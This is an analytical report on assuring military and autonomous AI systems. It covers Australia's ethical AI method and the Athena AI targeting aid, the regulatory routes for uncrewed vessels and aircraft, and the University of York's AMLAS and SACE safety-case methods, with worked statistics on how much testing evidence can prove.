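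They found the method comprehensive and flexible, but Devitt was an author of both works, so their criticisms are more informative than their praise. They thought twenty topics were too many for a small team and proposed scoring each from one to three and concentrating on the most serious. They also found that the method did not define basic terms, including "ethical AI" and "ethical risk", and that its facets had no clear connection to its tools. The law facet covered only a small part of the law, and "accountability" meant keeping records, although who would answer for a decision was the more pressing question.

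### Athena AI

Athena AI is software that marks people and objects that an armed force may not lawfully attack. It alerts the operator when it detects signs of surrender or injury, protected symbols or people who are not fighting. A small Australian company developed it with the Trusted Autonomous Systems centre. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), an article with the same title as the original report, describes how the team worked. Bornstein came from the company, and Devitt and Scholz were among the co-authors, so this account is not independent either.

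A former military lawyer first wrote scenarios in which someone must decide whether to attack despite having little information. In a typical scenario, the target is a vehicle driving through a city, and the likely harm to bystanders changes from moment to moment. The scenarios shaped the first user interface and the rules behind it. Philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists then helped the team write a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. Next, the team worked through a questionnaire about data, including what happens if the system mislabels something. The team recorded the risks it found in an ethical risk matrix, which it revisited at every project milestone.

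This work changed the design. The operator can see how confident the software is and the estimated chance of blast damage. The developers can trace each neural network to its training data, its settings and its results on footage outside that data. They also added training data to reduce ethical risks. The software gives advice to a person, who makes the decision.

All this is difficult to credit to the method, because the project began in 2018 and held its ethics workshops in 2019, well before the method was public. Roberson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the project's techniques went into the method, so Athena AI is only partly a test of it. A better test would compare two similar projects, one with the method and one without.

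The article does not report how often the software misses a surrendering soldier, nor does it mention a completed Article 36 review. Independent tests with operators were under way or still to come. These tests matter because operators may come to treat the absence of an alert as permission to attack. An operator in a hurry could forget that a person without a mark may be a civilian whom the software failed to recognise. The team planned to train operators in when to cross-check the software, but the article gives no results on whether they do.

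### Paperwork and conflicts of value

A common criticism of ethics guidance is that people can comply with it on paper without changing what they do. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) cites a study in which software developers and students who had read a code of ethics gave much the same answers as those who had not. It also warns that organisations that measure compliance only in numbers are likely to get superficial compliance. The "50 per cent complete" in the published risk matrix is open to this objection, since a team could reach 100 per cent without making anyone safer.

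Blanchard and colleagues object that the Australian method does not explain how to get from a facet to a requirement. A team may agree that AI should be lawful and controllable and still not know what to build. They add that the method does not specify the wider oversight that would make its results consistent across projects. They also argue that ethical principles conflict when people apply them to real cases, and that the principles alone cannot resolve the conflict.

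For example, engineers can make the drone's software more cautious, so that it labels any doubtful vehicle as a possible ambulance. It will then miss fewer ambulances but also spare more enemy lorries, which may later be used to kill soldiers or civilians. In the risk matrix, these two errors would be in separate rows with different assignees, and each assignee could report success while making the other's problem worse. The method does not specify who must decide how to balance the two errors.

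*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* anticipated part of this criticism. Workshop participants had noticed that existing sets of principles contradict one another, so the report offers questions and procedures instead of another set. It also recommends that projects which build ethical reasoning into machines state which moral theory they rely on. That would make a team's choices easier to examine, but a contractor would still choose the theory.

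In a 2021 draft, Devitt and Copeland made a more modest case for the tools, arguing that they assign a person to each risk and make people accountable for how they deal with it. They quoted the analyst Zoe Stanley-Lockman, an editor of the book they were writing for, who argued that contractors have reason to take the process seriously because an ethical or legal problem discovered late could delay or prevent a sale. Roberson and colleagues likewise think perfectionism hinders progress.

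These defences work better against the complaint about paperwork than against the one about conflicts of value. A named engineer with a deadline and a test to pass is more likely to act than one who has only read a list of principles. But a commander or a government should decide how to balance missed ambulances against missed enemy lorries. A procedure could at least require the contractor to refer that decision to them, but the Australian tools contain no such step.

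### The policy of 2026

Devitt and Copeland reported that by late 2021 Athena AI's developers had adopted the method and Australia was trying it out in a joint research programme with its closest allies, but the government had not formally adopted it. The Trusted Autonomous Systems centre later produced the Responsible AI for Defence toolkit, but it is not clear how many developers have used it.

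Roberson and colleagues thought voluntary use would not be enough. Ethical work takes a company time and money, and they argued that it would become normal practice only if Defence required it when buying and testing equipment.

The Department of Defence published its own rules in March 2026, in *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). They apply to every stage from research to disposal, in administration as well as combat. All use of AI must be lawful, follow five principles and have controls in proportion to the risk. The principles make an identifiable official accountable for outcomes and require staff to consider the effects on people. The technology must also be explainable, reliable and secure, and designed so that people can detect and correct unintended bias and harm.

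The main practical measure is the Accountable Officer, the official responsible for a system at its current life-cycle stage. This officer must document and accept the system's risks and limits, choose a suitable form of human control and make sure users are trained. When the system moves to its next stage, for example from purchase into service, the officer must explain the risks to a successor, and Defence must record the handover.

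This partly provides the accountability policy that Gaetjens and colleagues wanted. Like the risk matrix, it names a person for each responsibility, but that person is a Defence official rather than someone at the contractor. It does not resolve the case of the operator who never saw the vital message. Under the policy, all officials answer for their own contributions, but it gives no guidance on how much they must know before it is fair to blame them. It also has no rule for cases in which two of the principles conflict.

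The policy does not mention the method, the toolkit or any of the three tools. It cites the government's civilian AI policy and ethics framework as its models. An Accountable Officer could use the risk matrix to document risks, and a contract could include the plan for contractors, but the policy requires neither. No public document shows that Defence made the method compulsory.

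## Getting uncrewed vessels and aircraft approved in Australia

An uncrewed boat must satisfy safety rules that mostly assume a crew before the Australian forces can use it or a company can test it for them. Much of the Trusted Autonomous Systems centre's common-good work went into making approval easier. Its staff wrote a voluntary code of practice for small vessels, built an online guide to the rules and argued for a test range where developers would not need individual permits. They did less for aircraft, where the civil regulator already had a procedure for uncrewed models.

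### Rules that assume a crew

The Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) regulates civilian vessels. Most uncrewed boats come under its rules for domestic commercial vessels, a category that includes almost any craft doing commercial, government or research work in Australian waters. The category also includes the one-metre submersibles that scientists use, so AMSA has had to exempt them.

In *Submission to Independent Review of Domestic Commercial Vessel Safety Legislation*, written for the Trusted Autonomous Systems centre, Horne (2022) attributes most of the difficulty in approving uncrewed vessels to two legal definitions. The law defines "crew" as people working on board and the "master" as the person in command, without specifying where the master must be. A boat under 12 metres needs only one person, but the Australian Maritime Safety Authority had not accepted that someone supervising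 from shore could count as that person. An uncrewed boat therefore could not meet the crewing rules, and its owner had to ask for an exemption. By 2024, every autonomous vessel under the civil rules had relied on exemptions to operate, according to *Analysis of the current regulatory landscape for autonomous and remotely operated vessels*, by Horne, Grimley and colleagues, who all worked at the office of the Defence Seaworthiness Regulator by then.

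The civil rules do not apply to a "defence vessel". To qualify, a vessel must generally operate for military purposes, be under the command of a member of the armed forces, bear external marks of nationality and be "manned by seafarers under armed forces discipline". Read literally, the last requirement excludes a vessel with nobody on board.

Horne and colleagues cite legal scholars who think an uncrewed craft can still qualify. These scholars argue that a commander does not have to oversee every decision, as long as the system fulfils the commander's intent. The definition also supports their view because it lacks the phrase "on board", which appears in the civil definition of crew. A sailor steering the boat from a control room is under military discipline and could arguably be manning it. The argument is weaker for a boat that spends weeks out of contact with no sailor steering it. AMSA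 can only give guidance on the definition, and as of 2024 no court had settled its meaning.

The law of the sea defines a warship in similar terms and gives warships special rights and protections. In 2024 no autonomous vessel on the Defence Vessel Register flew the naval ensign or the national flag. Flying either would have implied that Australia regarded the vessel as a warship or a naval auxiliary.

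Even with a favourable ruling, the civil rules would apply to a boat meant for the Navy at least until the Navy takes it over, because companies usually build and test boats for Defence with civilian operators and without marks of nationality.

### A mapping boat on the civil route

Suppose a company builds a 5-metre uncrewed boat that maps the seabed near the coast at 6 knots. The civil rules require four things:

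1. a unique identifier, similar to a car's registration number;
2. a certificate of survey, which the owner obtains after an accredited marine surveyor has checked the boat's design and construction;
3. a certificate of operation, which depends on a safety management system and an evaluation of how many crew the boat needs;
4. certificates of competency for the master and crew.

Getting the identifier is easy. AMSA generally expects survey only for vessels of 12 metres or more and smaller ones that work well offshore, so the owner of the mapping boat can ask to skip it. The owner must seek an exemption from the crewing rules, because AMSA does not accept equally safe alternatives to them, although it often does for construction and equipment requirements.

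AMSA cannot grant an exemption that would jeopardise safety. It generally requires an uncrewed vessel to be as safe as a conventional one, with less strict requirements where the risk is low (AMSA, 2020). Because there are no technical standards for uncrewed vessels, the owner and AMSA have to work out what that means case by case. This is slow for developers, who may replace a prototype within six months.

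The process also works better for checking the hull than the software. Horne told the review that marine surveyors generally lack the skills to judge algorithms, and that a system that keeps learning may come to behave quite differently from the one AMSA approved. Applicants also cause delays. *Trust & Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021) describes operators who cite an AI system as a safety measure without explaining how it works or giving evidence that it is effective. For example, the owner of the mapping boat might tell AMSA that the software will avoid swimmers, without showing how often it detects them.

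### The same boat on the defence route

If the Navy owns and operates the boat, it comes under the Defence Seaworthiness Management System. Under this system, the Capability Manager, the person responsible for that equipment, can propose the standards the boat will meet, based on its design and task. The civil rules instead begin with a list of required certificates and then allow exceptions.

For the mapping boat, the manager first writes an Operating and Support Intent, which states where and when the boat will work and who will maintain and recover it. For example, it might exclude a bay while whales are migrating. A safety case then has to show that the Navy has removed the risks to people and the environment or reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. This includes dangers that a crew would normally deal with, such as a leak, or someone sending false GPS signals that could steer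 the boat off course without setting off an alarm.

These two documents are enough for a boat that isn't part of a larger system. If it is, the manager covers it in a seaworthiness case, which includes a safety and environment case and comes with a strategy for complying with Defence's rules. Either way, the boat must be listed on the Defence Vessel Register or an equivalent. In 2024 the regulator's office was preparing a separate register for autonomous vessels that fly no flag.

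Horne and colleagues conclude that this system can handle autonomous vessels if the regulator provides good guidance and stays in close contact with its users. They work for that regulator and do not follow a real vessel through the process. The flexibility has a drawback, because the person who proposes the standards is also responsible for getting the boat to do its job. Fixed technical rules would give reviewers something to compare a proposal with. Defence's new naval classification authority plans to include a division on remote and autonomous systems in its rules.

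### The Code of Practice

The centre's accreditation team set out to write the missing standards for small vessels. It began in 2021 by reviewing similar codes, including a British one, according to Spatial Source's *Code of practice for autonomous vehicles*. In April 2022 it published the *Australian Code of Practice*, which covers how to design, build, survey and operate autonomous and remotely operated vessels. The Code is voluntary and applies to vessels under 12 metres long that operate at no more than 10 knots.

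A developer who follows it describes how the boat will operate, assesses the risks in its design, writes a safety management system and works out what crew it needs on shore. The developer must also show that the boat complies with the international rules for preventing collisions. These rules are hard to apply because they were written for boats with people on board who can see their surroundings and decide what to do. The centre and Frazer-Nash Consultancy therefore wrote a guide that explains which collision rules apply to a given boat, what the boat must be able to do to follow them and how its owner can demonstrate that it does. The guide is also available as a digital tool on the RAS Gateway, the centre's website for people seeking approval.

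The published case study, *A Case Study in the Application of Trusted Autonomous Systems* (Stotz, Catton and Cameron, 2024), describes how Gibbs & Cox Australia used the Code while building EMAPS, a 5.85-metre vessel that draws power from its environment. Stotz, Catton and Cameron all worked for the company. They found the Code and its supporting documents invaluable for understanding AMSA's process, especially the worked examples for two similar boats. They also engaged surveyors early to avoid expensive design changes.

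The boat did not fit the Code neatly because, although it normally travels at 6 knots, it can reach 17, well above the limit. The centre's guidance also has a table for deciding, from a boat's mass and speed, whether it can skip survey. Stotz and colleagues found that EMAPS, which weighs 1,200 kilograms, scored 60,000 at 10 knots but exceeded the limit of 100,000 at full speed. The guidance therefore pointed towards a full survey, but AMSA advised the company to seek an exemption.

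Stotz and colleagues wrongly give these scores in kilojoules, the unit of energy. They multiplied half the boat's mass in kilograms by the square of its speed in knots, which does not produce kilojoules. At full speed, the boat actually has about 46 kilojoules of energy, roughly as much as a 1.5-tonne car at 28 kilometres an hour. Any boat of this size would fall under a limit of 100,000 true kilojoules, so another developer who calculated the energy correctly could reach the opposite answer.

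The company planned to start with a 14-day exemption for sea trials, which requires a surveyor to confirm in writing that the boat can operate safely. It would then apply for exemptions of 90 days at a time while it gathered what it needed for a longer one. When the case study appeared, the company had drafted its applications but not submitted them. The study is good evidence that the Code helps a developer prepare an application, but it cannot show whether the Code speeds up approval or makes boats safer. It also provides little evidence about unsupervised operation, because someone on shore always watches EMAPS and can take control at any moment.

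Some of the findings would help a regulator. Writing the operating and emergency procedures revealed more hazards than formally listing each part and how it might fail. Stotz and colleagues made 16 recommendations, several on matters where they found no adequate requirements. They wanted standards for autonomy software and its cyber security, a process for certifying onshore control stations, and rules for what a boat should do when it loses power or its communications link.

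### The ReefWorks sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator waives some of its usual requirements within fixed limits. In May 2023 AMSA approved one for uncrewed vessels at the inshore test range of ReefWorks, a facility near Townsville that belongs to the Australian Institute of Marine Science (AIMS). For five years, developers can test vessels up to 12 metres long there at up to 20 knots without applying for a permit, according to AIMS's *ReefWorks granted Australia’s first permit-free marine tech testing status* (2023). The centre, AIMS and a maritime training and consulting company had argued for the idea.

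The sandbox replaces a review of each boat with controls on location and boat type. The limits on length and speed reduce the harm a collision could do. The range lies in shallow water inside a controlled scientific zone of the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, which should reduce the number of people and boats nearby. Location probably matters more than speed, since a boat at 20 knots has four times the kinetic energy it would have at the Code's limit of 10 knots. ReefWorks also has its own engineers and a regulatory compliance expert.

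These controls protect people if a boat behaves unexpectedly, which makes the range a good place to find faults. However, a clean record at ReefWorks does not show how the boat would behave in a busy harbour or after losing contact far from land, so a developer would need other evidence before operating it in either situation.

It is hard to find out who has used the sandbox. AIMS (2023) lists five users of the ReefWorks ranges in their first year: ADR, Unique Group, Edge ROV, James Cook University and Surfbee. But ReefWorks opened in 2022, so most of that year came before the sandbox. AIMS promised to share lessons with regulators, but no public report gives the number of tests under the sandbox or how often boats lost contact, hit something or needed a person to take over. Those figures would help AMSA decide whether to renew the arrangement in 2028 or copy it elsewhere.

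An earlier event at ReefWorks has the same limitation. In September 2022 the centre gathered ten vessels that can operate uncrewed. They completed an obstacle course, avoided collisions and reacted to poor visibility, according to AIMS's *Uncrewed boats put to test in Australian first* (2022), which mentions no failures. The centre used the event to try out its guide to the collision rules, and Horne said it produced useful feedback.

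### Uncrewed aircraft

The Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) regulates civilian aircraft, and by 2021 its rules included a part for uncrewed aircraft. Operators have relatively little to prove if they stay within standard conditions, but to go beyond them they must show that the flight will not make aviation less safe.

CASA adopted an international method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, to assess uncrewed flights. The applicant describes the flight, then estimates the danger to people on the ground, which depends on the aircraft's size and speed and on who is below. The applicant also estimates the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. Together, the two estimates determine how many safety measures the operator needs and how strong the evidence for each must be. A drone that maps an empty beach from low altitude needs far fewer measures and much less evidence than a larger one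 flying over a town.

Devitt and colleagues praised the approach for being based on risk but found that it took little account of autonomy. Releasing an autonomous aircraft required CASA's approval, but the rules did not specify what the applicant had to show about the aircraft's software. CASA applied the same requirements to a hobbyist's remotely piloted drone and a fully autonomous aircraft. In 2021, CASA no longer assumed that someone was on board, but like AMSA, it had no answer to how to judge a machine's decisions. Uncrewed aircraft usually flew at low altitude, away from other traffic, but Devitt and colleagues expected this separation to become impractical as uses for the aircraft multiplied.

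Military aircraft come under a different regulator, the Defence Aviation Safety Authority, which also sets requirements for uncrewed aircraft according to risk.

The centre's accreditation staff intended to cover sea, air and land. They helped to write *Trust & Safety* and in 2022 published a guide to the assurance and accreditation of autonomous systems in Australia. But most of the tools that Horne listed for the review that year were for vessels, and none was specifically for aircraft. The focus on vessels was sensible because boat owners had no tailored rules.

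### Who should write the rules

The best argument for letting outsiders draft standards is that the regulator needs the help. AMSA's policy is to draw on third-party expertise, and the people who build these boats know more about how they fail than the regulator does. The centre also went from reviewing foreign codes to publishing its own in under a year, while an international code for autonomous ships took nearly a decade.

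That knowledge is also a danger. Stamp argues in *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems* that regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, is more likely when technology companies know much more than their regulators. The centre existed to get autonomous machines into use, and arms manufacturers were among its founding members, so it was not a neutral adviser. Horne (2022), in *Submission in response to the Independent Review of Domestic Commercial Vessel Safety*, urged AMSA not to "start from scratch" when the centre's Code already existed. Earlier that year the centre had proposed a new unit to provide regulatory support to companies and Defence, which would have given the centre an interest in how its own rules worked.

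The experts in this field are also a small group. Clare East, who co-wrote the centre's 2022 guide, had managed maritime regulation at AMSA, according to the podcast episode *Regulation of novel technology*. East also gave editorial feedback on the Gibbs & Cox case study. Such overlap is common in a new field in a small country, but it means few people outside the group have checked the work.

There is no sign that the Code is too lenient. In the one published case, AMSA asked for less than was in the centre's guidance. The Code is also voluntary, so AMSA keeps the final decision. This is a reasonable safeguard for hulls, lights and emergency plans, because surveyors can recognise a weak standard. It is much weaker for software. AMSA has no software standards of its own and no surveyors with the right skills, so it could not easily tell whether a test was too easy.

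Horne's later submission went further, suggesting that self-certification might have a role, as in Australia's plans for automated cars. It also proposed general exemptions for "trusted partners" such as Defence. These ideas would save time for organisations with good safety records, but self-certification would let developers both set the tests for their own software and decide whether it passes. AMSA should first hire or pay for independent software expertise, and require operators with exemptions to report failures, so that it has its own evidence about which tests work.

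### Plans for 2026 and beyond

Exemptions are likely to remain important for some years. The government's independent review found in its 2022 interim report that requiring every commercial vessel to hold certificates of survey and operation was unnecessary for safety, and recommended changing the law. In July 2025 AMSA reissued several general exemptions for another three to five years, according to its *Changes to national law general exemptions from 1 July 2025* (2025).

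AMSA's regulatory program for July 2026 to June 2027 includes no project specifically for autonomous vessels, but three of its reviews could affect them. One covers survey certificates, including the exemption that developers use for temporary trials. Another covers AMSA's policy on novel vessels, a category that includes autonomous vessels longer than 12 metres. The third will redesign the accreditation scheme for marine surveyors over several years and could open it to people who understand software. Changes from any of these reviews could make parts of the centre's Code and website out of date.

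The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. Governments will try it out before the IMO writes a mandatory version, which it expects to adopt by July 2030 and bring into force in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

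The code sets goals rather than prescribing equipment. Shahbakhsh explains in *Inside the MASS Code* that approval covers the whole operation, including the control centre on shore, the division of tasks between people and software, and the ship's operating limits. A developer can choose any technology but has to produce evidence that it works under those conditions.

The code will cover few of the vessels in Australian defence research, because it applies only to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more and excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and government ships on non-commercial service. But it settles a question for large cargo ships that has troubled the owners of small boats in Australia. A ship must have a master who is responsible for it at all times, but the master does not have to be on board.

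## The University of York's safety case method for machine learning

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method for building a safety case for a machine-learned component, such as software that detects pedestrians. Researchers at the University of York published it in February 2021. The method has six stages, from deciding what the component must do to testing it inside the finished machine. Each stage has a template for the safety argument and a list of evidence to collect.

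### A civilian programme with links to defence

AMLAS came out of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which began in January 2018 with money from Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports work on engineering safety. The University of York describes it as a £12 million programme. The programme has since become the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a partnership between the university and the foundation.

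Most of the work is civilian. The programme's 26 demonstrator projects covered fields including shipping, space and healthcare, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's online guidance, the *Body of Knowledge*, draws on projects in social care, road vehicles, factories, hospitals and aviation, none labelled as defence.

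The method's links to defence are mostly through individual people. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) lists only the foundation and the university as funders, but two of the 12 people it acknowledges for reviewing a draft, Rob Ashmore and Alec Banks, worked at Dstl. It also cites an earlier paper by Ashmore and two of the York authors for the four properties it uses to judge training data. Ashmore and a York researcher had also worked with 19 others on general safety objectives, published as *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and colleagues, 2019). Dstl also drew on work from outside York, paying the consultancy Adelard to write reusable safety arguments for autonomous systems, according to Adelard's project page, *Dstl*.

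### Scoping and safety requirements

AMLAS runs alongside development, and a problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. At the end of each stage, the team fills in the argument template, a diagram of claims and evidence. The process produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system. The method is mainly for software that learns from labelled examples before it enters service and does not keep learning afterwards. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate many of the steps with a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

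In the first stage, scoping, the team decides which of the car's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct positions. The team claims that the component meets this requirement in the environment the team has defined, and supports the claim by describing the car, the roads it will use and the component's role, including any backup from other sensors or a human driver.

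Scoping can fail because AMLAS takes the requirements for the whole car as given. If the engineers who wrote them never considered people who cross elsewhere, the detector could pass every test and the car could still hit someone. The team may also expect too much of a human driver, since people who supervise a machine tend to accept its output.

The second stage turns the requirement into something testers can measure in an image. The component draws a box around each pedestrian, and the example sets these requirements:

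- no box may be more than 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian;
- the position must be within 5 pixels of the true one;
- the component must identify any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93;
- it must perform as required across the expected range of lighting, whatever the person's pose.

Here the team claims that these requirements preserve the meaning of the original requirement and that the model satisfies them. Experts can review the translation, or the team can simulate a car whose detector exactly meets the requirements and see whether it drives safely.

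Meaning can be lost in this translation, as the example's numbers show. The 10 per cent limit rules out boxes that are too big but allows one that covers only a pedestrian's legs. The distance that five pixels represents on the road varies. For a camera with a 60-degree view, it is about 15 centimetres at 50 metres if the image is 1,920 pixels wide, but about 45 centimetres if it is 640 pixels wide. The accuracy figure is also ambiguous. If the team counts every correct answer equally and 95 images in 100 contain no people, a detector that never reports anyone will score 95 per cent. The team needs separate limits for missed people and false alarms.

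### Data and training

In the third stage, the team argues that the data are good enough for building and testing the model. It writes requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, the four properties listed in Ashmore's paper. It then collects three sets of data, one for building the model, one for the developers' own tests and one for a final check. It logs how it obtained and altered the data and records whether each set meets the requirements.

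For the crossing, relevance means that images should be taken from roughly where the camera will sit on the car, and that images for a European car should show European street furniture. Accuracy depends on everyone labelling pedestrians in the same way, for example by marking the edge of the body closest to the road. Hawkins and colleagues consider using JAAD, a public collection of road videos. It has extensive labels and shows pedestrians in many poses, but it covers a limited range of crossings, so a development team would have to justify relying on it.

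Gaps in the data are most common for unusual combinations of conditions. In another of the guidance's examples, software must recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Even a large collection can have no pictures for many of them. Some events, such as a small child running in front of a fast car, are too dangerous to stage. Simulated images can fill some of the gaps, but the team must then show that they are realistic enough.

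In the fourth stage, model learning, the team trains several candidate models and chooses one. It claims that it developed the model soundly and that the model meets the safety requirements on the developers' test data. The evidence is the test results and a log of the main decisions, with reasons. For the crossing, the team might choose a deep neural network, a type of model that works well on video, and reject any candidate that falls below 0.93.

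A model can fail here by fitting accidental details of its training images, so that it does well on those images and badly on new ones. If too many errors come from images taken in bright sunlight, the team may have to collect more such images. The developers' test data also become less informative as the team uses them to choose among more candidate models, because one may score best by luck.

### Verification and deployment

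The fifth stage is verification, which tests the claim that the model still meets each safety requirement on new inputs. Testers who are sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement, using data the developers have never seen. For the crossing, they would measure accuracy, position and box size again, concentrating on difficult conditions such as fog, blur from a dirty lens and partly hidden people. Mathematical proofs can supplement the tests for some properties. The testers record their results and how they kept the data secret.

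Keeping the test images secret matters because developers who know them can fix the errors on those images without fixing the underlying weakness. Testers also need to report results separately for each condition, because an average can hide poor performance in one of them. If one image in ten shows dusk and the rest show daylight, a detector that is right on 97 per cent of the daylight images and 60 per cent of the dusk images averages slightly over 93 per cent.

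In the sixth stage, deployment, the team puts the model into the car. The team claims that the component still meets its original safety requirements there and will continue to meet them in service. It lists the errors it expects, designs a response to each and tests the car in realistic scenarios, with the real hardware where possible. For example, the car can ignore a gap of a few frames in which the detector loses a pedestrian, because people do not vanish. If the team has assumed daylight, the car must monitor the light and hand control to a human driver when it gets too dark.

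At this point the example's accuracy requirement drops from 93 to 80 per cent, without explanation. The car compensates for errors on single images by taking the majority result from several consecutive ones. If the errors were independent, the majority of five images would be right about 94 per cent of the time. But consecutive images are nearly identical, and a detector that misses a person in a dark coat in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next four, so in the worst case voting brings no improvement.

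Deployment can also fail if a simulator leaves out something important, such as reflections that confuse a sensor, or if the car's computer is too slow for the model. Hawkins and colleagues say little about collecting evidence once the car is in service and refer readers to other guidance.

### What a clean test record can show

An accuracy of 93 per cent is a low standard for a component on which someone's life depends. A much higher standard is hard to support with testing alone, even when the component passes every test.

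Suppose a component fails each test with the same unknown probability *p*, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, set this chance equal to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

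*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of *n* tests without a failure would be less than about 5 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

About 43 tests without a failure are enough to support a failure rate below 7 per cent, equivalent to an accuracy above 0.93. To support a rate below one missed pedestrian in a million, the team needs three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test fails. If the target is less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours of driving, the team needs 30 million hours without one, which would take 100 cars 34 years of driving day and night. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the developers retrain the model.

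The assumption that tests are independent is weak because large numbers of tests are easy to collect only when they resemble each other. At 30 frames a second, a camera records three million images in about 28 hours. If those images show only 3,000 people crossing, and the detector tends to see or miss the same person throughout, the team has closer to 3,000 independent tests, and the upper bound is about one in a thousand.

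The rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what the component will meet in service. Suppose snow makes up 1 per cent of a car's driving and none of its tests. If the detector always fails in snow, its failure rate in service is at least 1 per cent, however many tests it has passed. Testers following AMLAS deliberately look for difficult cases. This is a good way to find faults, but the proportion of failures in such tests is not an estimate of the failure rate on ordinary roads. A team that wants to find faults and also estimate that rate needs a separate set of tests for each purpose.

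A fair sample may be impossible to obtain for a military system, because an enemy can look for the inputs the component handles worst and produce more of them. Adelard's *Autonomy* likewise argues that evidence from trials and experience is unlikely to be enough by itself, especially once security threats are considered.

If a separate safeguard catches 99 of every 100 pedestrians the detector misses, the detector can miss one in 10,000 and the overall rate will still be one in a million. Testing the detector 30,000 times without a miss would support the one-in-10,000 rate. The calculation is wrong if the detector and safeguard tend to fail together, for example because fog blinds both the camera and the backup sensor. Such questions concern the whole vehicle, which is outside the scope of AMLAS.

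### SACE and the whole system

York's companion method, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), covers the whole machine and its surroundings. York first issued it in July 2022. The current version, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), mainly revises the verification stage.

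SACE has eight stages. The team first defines where and how the machine will operate, identifies situations in which its decisions could cause harm, and specifies how it must behave to stay safe. From this the team derives safety requirements, justifies the design and deals with new failures that the design could introduce. It then considers what happens when the machine leaves its intended conditions, and finally verifies the result. The team uses AMLAS for any part of the machine that has learned from data.

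The description of the surroundings has to include whatever affects safety. For an office robot, "door" is not specific enough, because some sensors cannot detect a translucent door. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, the team should treat children and adults separately. But too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

The main claim is that the machine is safe enough throughout its working life. One part of the argument covers the intended conditions, and the other covers everything outside them. The second part is especially important for armed forces. A bus company can keep its vehicles off roads the team did not consider, but an enemy may deliberately force a military vehicle into such a situation. The team has to show that the vehicle will recognise when it has left its intended conditions and reduce the risk, although stopping may be the wrong response under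 fire.

SACE leaves out several matters that a military user would need to settle. It assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe" and dealt with the legal and ethical questions. It covers work done before the machine enters service but not safety management afterwards. It also deals with one machine at a time, so it does not cover the additional risks of machines cooperating in a swarm.

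### Reinforcement learning and general-purpose models

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trying actions and receiving rewards or penalties. AMLAS covers this only in a brief remark that its guidance may help, particularly with safety requirements and data. The later stages are harder to apply because the data depend on the software's actions. A fixed set of labelled test images therefore cannot show whether the software behaves well over a long sequence of actions.

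York's *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) returns to this type of learning within a wider framework. It discusses software that learns to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One danger is that the software recommends a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high. Developers can penalise that choice in training, and the safety case should connect the penalty to the clinical danger. The team still needs to test whether the software has learned to avoid the action, because the penalty does not guarantee that it has.

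The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument has four parts. The first concerns ethics, including whether some people bear the risks while others get the benefits. The second covers the whole system and uses SACE. The third covers models trained for a specific purpose and uses AMLAS. The fourth covers general-purpose models, such as large language models, whose developers do not know in advance where people will use them.

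One of the paper's examples, a satellite that looks for wildfires and alerts the emergency services, shows how system-level dangers become technical requirements. The services could miss a fire, so the system must detect 95 per cent of the active fires its instrument records, locate each to within 200 metres and raise the alarm within three hours. The services could also respond to a fire that does not exist, so the system must produce no more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month. These requirements avoid the ambiguity of the single accuracy figure in the pedestrian example.

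For general-purpose models, the evidence includes tests of what a model can do, independent audits and attempts by experts to make it misbehave. This part of the framework is the least developed, and in 2025 Habli and colleagues could cite only preliminary templates and examples.

Their approach differs from the safety cases that AI companies were considering. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early ones to argue that a model was safe because it lacked dangerous abilities. It predicted that this argument would stop working as models improved, and that developers would then have to show that people could not use those abilities to cause unacceptable harm. Habli and colleagues object that a model cannot cause harm on its own, and that the danger depends on who uses it, for what purpose and as part of which system. This is the more useful starting point for an army that wants a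 language model to summarise intelligence, because a model with no dangerous abilities in the companies' sense could still leave out the only mention of civilians in a building.

### The Nimrod safety case

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved and start from the claim that it is safe, so they may look for evidence that supports this claim and overlook the rest. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the main criticisms of safety cases, along with a lack of guidance on building good arguments and poor treatment of uncertainty. AMLAS provides that guidance, but its templates may encourage the bias because they already contain claims such as "the data are sufficient" and the team only has to add the support.

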